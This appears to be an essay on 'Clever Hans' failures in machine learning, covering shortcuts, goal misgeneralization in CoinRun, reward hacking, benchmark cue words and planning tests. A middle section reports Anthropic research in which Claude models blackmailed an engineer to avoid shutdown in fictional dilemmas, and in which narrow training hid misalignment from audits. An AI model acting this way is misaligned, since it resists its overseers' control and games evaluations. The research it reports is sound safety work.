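The formal definition of a spurious feature is still disputed. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey now titled *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which treats "Clever Hans behavior" as another name for shortcuts, objects that a spurious feature may predict the label perfectly in the available data.

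Its own definition depends on which features the developers say are relevant to the task. Any correlation between the label and another feature is spurious, and a model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. The water in the background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify the birds by habitat, the water is relevant and the birds' bodies are spurious.

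This answers much of the objection. The task determines whether a model's rule is a fault, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. Anyone who cut the source tag out of the horse picture would have seen the Fisher vector model stop finding a horse, whatever they thought the model was for. The answer requires developers to state the task before they run the test. Otherwise, they can excuse any failure by redefining the task to fit the rule the model learned.

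### From wrong cues to wrong goals

Unlike a classifier, which only gives answers, an agent takes a series of actions, so it can also pursue the wrong goal skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for results. In the paper's best-known example, the agent plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. It starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any.

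The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, though, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin, just as a classifier can score equally well by using a mark that matches every label. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

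A simple success rate can hide this failure, because the agent often runs into the coin on its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

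Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall that the coin had always been next to. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 tests where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. But a small share of counterexamples is not always enough. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. When they varied the cheese's place within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

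*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers models trained in other ways. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model that received correct feedback in training behaves, in new conditions, in a way that fits a different goal, even though it has the capabilities it needs for the intended one. A model counts as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The definition concerns behaviour, so the model need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

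One of Shah and colleagues' agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared the space with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When they substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs included the reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability because the agent was no longer doing anything competently.

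In another example, researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which an assistant asked for the values of two unknowns and then calculated a sum. When they gave Gopher 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it generated a question about the value of 6 before giving the answer.

The agent that followed the bot resembles Hans most closely, because it too relied on another party for the right answer. This comparison and the one between Hans and the CoinRun agent are both inferences. Langosco and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues' work on shortcuts but don't mention Hans by name.

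Reward hacking, as with the pinball agent, is a different problem, in which the reward itself leaves room for behaviour that the designers did not want. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that paused *Tetris* to avoid losing. They treat such loopholes as another kind of shortcut. It is still useful to keep the terms apart, because each fault calls for a different repair:

| Term | What is wrong | What a test would show |
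|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The data link the label to a feature outside the task | The link disappears when someone varies the feature independently; no model is needed |
| Shortcut | The model's rule relies on such a feature | A high score on a same-distribution test and a low one on a shifted test |
| Goal misgeneralization | The agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward | Competent behaviour but low reward in new conditions |
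| Reward hacking | The reward leaves a loophole | High reward, even in training conditions, without the result the designers wanted |

### Training on cases like the test

The difference between a same-distribution test and a shifted one also matters in safety training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour away. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

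Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in dilemmas like those in the test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the transcripts, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

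Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of cases like the test, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post on the same work, reports a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail on that test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

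The shorter post does not mention Clever Hans, and connecting the two is a looser inference than for CoinRun because Kutasov and colleagues did not identify a particular cue, remove it or reverse it. Their results are good evidence that the improvement did not carry over to other situations, but the model may have learned any of several narrow rules.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that a model's earlier training can influence which values it takes from such examples. They first trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen. The examples fit both sets of values, just as a coin at the end of every level fit two goals.

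## Do language models give right answers for the wrong reasons?

Critics who compare language models with Clever Hans make at least three charges. One is that the model picks up surface cues in the test questions, another is that the person prompting the model steers it to the right answer, and a third is that the training procedure reveals answers. Any of these could be true of a model when the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

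### Cue words in an argument test

Niven and Kao (2019) documented an unusually clear case of surface cues in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. They tested BERT, an early Google language model, on a benchmark of short arguments. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

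BERT's best run out of 20 got 77% right, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. This was suspicious, because answering the questions requires knowledge about things like search engines and monopolies, which the benchmark doesn't supply. Niven and Kao deleted the claims and reasons and trained BERT on the pairs of statements alone. Those statements aren't enough to judge an argument, but BERT's best run still scored 71%.

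The strongest cue was the word "not". In 64% of the questions, only one of the two statements contained it, and that statement was the right one 61% of the time. In the test questions alone, it was right only 52% of the time, so "not" can explain only a little of BERT's score. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", also helped predict the answer.

To cancel the cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of every test question with the claim negated, which made the other statement correct. Each pair of statements then appeared twice with opposite answers, so a model that looked only at the statements would get one right and one wrong. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance. Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension is fair for the models they trained. But those models had learned from questions full of cues, so the result doesn't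 show what BERT could have learned from questions without them.

### Stories about false beliefs

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) made the same criticism of much stronger models. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a standard test of it, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The right answer is that Sally will look for it in the basket. Based on 40 such stories, another researcher had reported that newer language models acquired this ability spontaneously.

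Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on six sets of tasks. They also altered the stories so that the character could see or learn the truth, for example by making the containers transparent or by putting the object on a container instead of in it. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the original questions about moved objects correctly, but got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on top. An older model, davinci-002, got 67% right with transparent containers and 71% with the object on top.

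A score of 0% is more revealing than a score near 50%, because a model guessing at random would have been right about half the time. GPT-4 instead kept giving the answer that fitted the original story. The sample was small, with 73 examples of this type across all the versions, but chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

It is less clear why GPT-4 did this. It may have matched the stories to well-known ones in its training data, which OpenAI has not published. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that people seldom mention details that don't matter, and that training to follow instructions may lead newer models to treat every detail as important. GPT-4 would then have given too much weight to the move and too little to the glass.

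### Altered questions in 2026

BERT and the first GPT-4 are now far behind the best models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, each family based on a question that at least one model had got wrong.

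The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%. Weaker models lost much more. Random errors can explain part of this drop, because a model that errs at random on 3% of questions will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The result shows that the models are not fully reliable, but it doesn't show that they use a shortcut. Testing for a shortcut would require varying a suspected cue, as Shapira and colleagues did with the transparent containers.

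Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Trick questions in text have become a weaker argument against the best models. The website for SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test that includes many such questions, used to say that ordinary people outperformed every model, but that statement is now crossed out. The human score, from nine people, was 83.7%, and the crossed-out passage gives 81.9% for Claude Fable.

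### Who supplied the answer?

The second charge is closest to what happened in von Osten's courtyard. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, made it in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. His group had tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard set of planning problems, and about 30% of its plans were correct. When the group disguised the names of the objects and actions, far fewer of GPT-4's plans were correct, although the change did not hinder ordinary planning software.

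Other researchers reported better results when a person gave the model hints and asked it to try again. Kambhampati objects that the person often knows which solutions are right. The model may only be guessing while the person, perhaps without meaning to steer it, rejects the bad guesses and stops at a good one. He thinks the person then deserves the credit for any accuracy.

A user who knows the answer can make a model seem much more accurate than it is. Suppose a model's guesses are right 30% of the time and independent of one another. If the user says "try again" after each wrong guess, the model will reach a right answer within five guesses 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). The user has only told the model when to stop, which is also the only help Hans received.

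Kambhampati recommends having a program check the model's plans and send the errors back to it. This doesn't make the model a better planner, but it removes the person from the process and makes clear that the success comes from the model and the checker together. He also asks whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or merely urge the model to think harder.

Kambhampati aims this objection at "chain of thought" prompting, but it is much weaker for some of the methods that term covers. If someone tells a model once to reason step by step and then leaves it alone, what that person knows can't affect when the model stops. Shapira and colleagues see a subtler risk even then, which is that the prompt can reveal the structure of the task. For instance, telling GPT-4 to consider what each character can see would have pointed it to the transparent containers.

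The possibility that the questioner is steering the model is a serious objection to evidence from demonstrations and from long conversations in which an expert keeps correcting the model. It doesn't explain scores on benchmarks where a program asks each question once and grades the answer.

### How training can give the answer away

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) attributes the problem to the training procedure. Most language models learn by predicting the next token of existing texts. At each step the model receives the true text up to that point, even if it would have predicted something else, which is called teacher forcing. When the model is used after training, it has to continue from its own output instead.

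Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a very simple task to show what can go wrong. A path-star graph has a centre with several separate arms running outwards. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the centre and the far end of one arm, and has to write out the path between the two. Suppose one arm runs 7, 3, 9, 4 and the other runs 7, 8, 2, 5, and the goal is 5. The right answer is 7, 8, 2, 5. Training then goes as follows:

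1. To predict the 2, the model already has the 8 from the true answer. It needs only to look up the connection that leads outwards from 8.
2. To predict the 5, it has the 2, and the same look-up works.
3. To predict the 8, it has only the 7, which leads to both 3 and 8. It has to find out which arm ends at 5, and the look-up can't do that.
4. Once the model has learned the look-up, the 2 and the 5 teach it nothing more. It has to learn the whole search from the 8 alone.

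Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up the Clever Hans cheat. It does harm because it leaves the model with only the first node to learn from. The model could solve the task by tracing the path backwards from the goal, but tracing only part of the path would not improve its predictions. If each step had ten candidate procedures and the path had five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only the right one would improve them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the length of the path.

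Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments fit this account. They trained several models, including GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models learned the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with $d$ arms, they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, the same as picking an arm at random. When they were given the first node of a random arm, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

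The strongest evidence came from two changes to the training. When the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, they could look up each node from the one before, and even small models solved the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the true answer in the input with a meaningless symbol, so the models could not cheat by reading it. The models then failed to learn even the training examples for most graphs, but for some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples too.

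Unlike the image classifiers, which passed a test drawn from the same distribution as their training data, the path-finding models fail such a test at once, so nobody would mistake them for good path-finders. The name "Clever Hans" suits their training, which keeps revealing the answer to them, better than it suits the result.

Later work has confirmed the fault and found ways around it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked the order in which a model learned the nodes. Accuracy on the first node after the centre rose on the training graphs but stayed at chance on new ones, which suggests that the model was memorising. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained with a different objective solved close to 100% of the graphs in every shape tested. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token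 Prediction* (2026) found that training a model to predict several tokens at once worked better than training it to predict one, both on path-finding and on more realistic reasoning problems. It also proves that, in a simplified two-layer network, this training leads the model to attend to the goal first and trace the path back.

These replies concede that ordinary next-token training can fail on this task. That doesn't settle how much the failure matters for large language models, and *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls the task an extreme case. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes research in which the middle layers of a next-token model, GPT-J-6B, could be used to predict two or three tokens ahead. The survey takes this as proof of planning, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the next few words can often be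 predicted from the text so far.

Current models can write out their working, which is a better reason to doubt that the cheat limits them. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that the first node is hard because the model has to trace the path without writing it out before it answers. Judging from their reversal experiment, a model that first wrote the path backwards from the goal would face the easy version of the task. This suggests that the failure depends heavily on making the model answer immediately.

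### Morgan's Canon and the opposite error

In the 1890s the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule, known as Morgan's Canon, to machine learning. They say researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain what it does.

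Niven and Kao showed that cues could "adequately" explain a model's score, because they trained a model on the cues alone and it recovered most of the score. A critic who only suggests that a model may be using some cue has not met that standard. As the tasks get harder and the answers longer, it also becomes harder to say what the cue could be.

The canon guards against crediting a model with too much, but researchers can also credit it with too little. Shapira and colleagues write that a model which fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. This is reasonable if "in general" means "without exception", but few people would meet that standard in any subject. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning with questions about how things would be arranged after something in a picture moved. People got 84% right when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5%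 when it changed the answer. On one type of question where the answer changed, they scored 54%, and every wrong answer they gave was the one that had been right before the movement. Nobody would conclude from these errors that people can't reason about space, and GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with the transparent containers.

Linguists and philosophers distinguish competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky made prominent in the 1960s. Competence is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion, when they may be tired, distracted or short of memory. Someone can therefore fail at a task despite having the competence for it. Hans was the opposite case, since he performed excellently with no competence in arithmetic.

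A defender could use the distinction between ability and performance to excuse any failure, so it is useful only if the two explanations predict different results. Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail easy questions because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. Their five best models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, which favours inconsistency. But extra reasoning helped little on picture questions, which looks more like a limit of the models' vision.

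Sometimes the test is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, all of which contained flaws such as wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions. Errors in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the supposed mistakes the experts examined, so the published scores substantially understated what the models could do. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

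### Questions to which nobody knew the answer

Pfungst's first check was to make sure that nobody present knew the answer. With an open conjecture in mathematics, nobody knows the answer to begin with. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

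Treating an open conjecture as a test without knowledge is an inference from Pfungst's method, though Kambhampati's argument also supports it. He attributes steering to people who know which solutions are right, and doubts that this kind of prompting helps much when they don't. Nobody knew a proof of local smoothing. A mathematician writing the prompt could have passed on a suspicion that the conjecture was true, or methods that had worked on related problems. But nobody could have accidentally given away a proof, which is a long series of steps, each of which has to follow from earlier ones.

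The model also can't have memorised a published solution, because there wasn't one, or picked the right option from cue words, because it had no options to pick from. Lean then checked the proof without having revealed the answer beforehand, just as Pfungst and von Osten told each other their whispered numbers only after Hans had tapped.

A model might still succeed by producing huge numbers of attempts until one passes a check, and Kambhampati could then credit the model and the checker jointly. OpenAI's earlier release of results on 372 open problems makes this less plausible as a general explanation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost every result came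 from a single agent working from a single prompt. The company published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much mathematical advice the other prompts contained.

PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue* quotes Kambhampati as saying in April 2025 that true discoveries require going beyond "humanity's knowledge closure", which language models cannot do. If the closure is everything that follows logically from what people already know, every proof lies inside it and no theorem could count against him, but human mathematicians don't go beyond it by proving theorems either. If he meant only what people have already worked out, the proof of local smoothing shows that he was wrong.

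None of this shows how a model arrives at a proof. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important papers in the earlier release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has the stated contribution of making two existing methods compatible. Much human mathematics also combines known methods, so combining them would hardly be a wrong reason for a right answer.

Open problems are also poor evidence of reliability, because the successes get most of the attention. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced the 372 results, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of those as full solutions. By that count, the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted. That rate isn't bad for problems that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve, but it doesn't show how often the same model will miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph.
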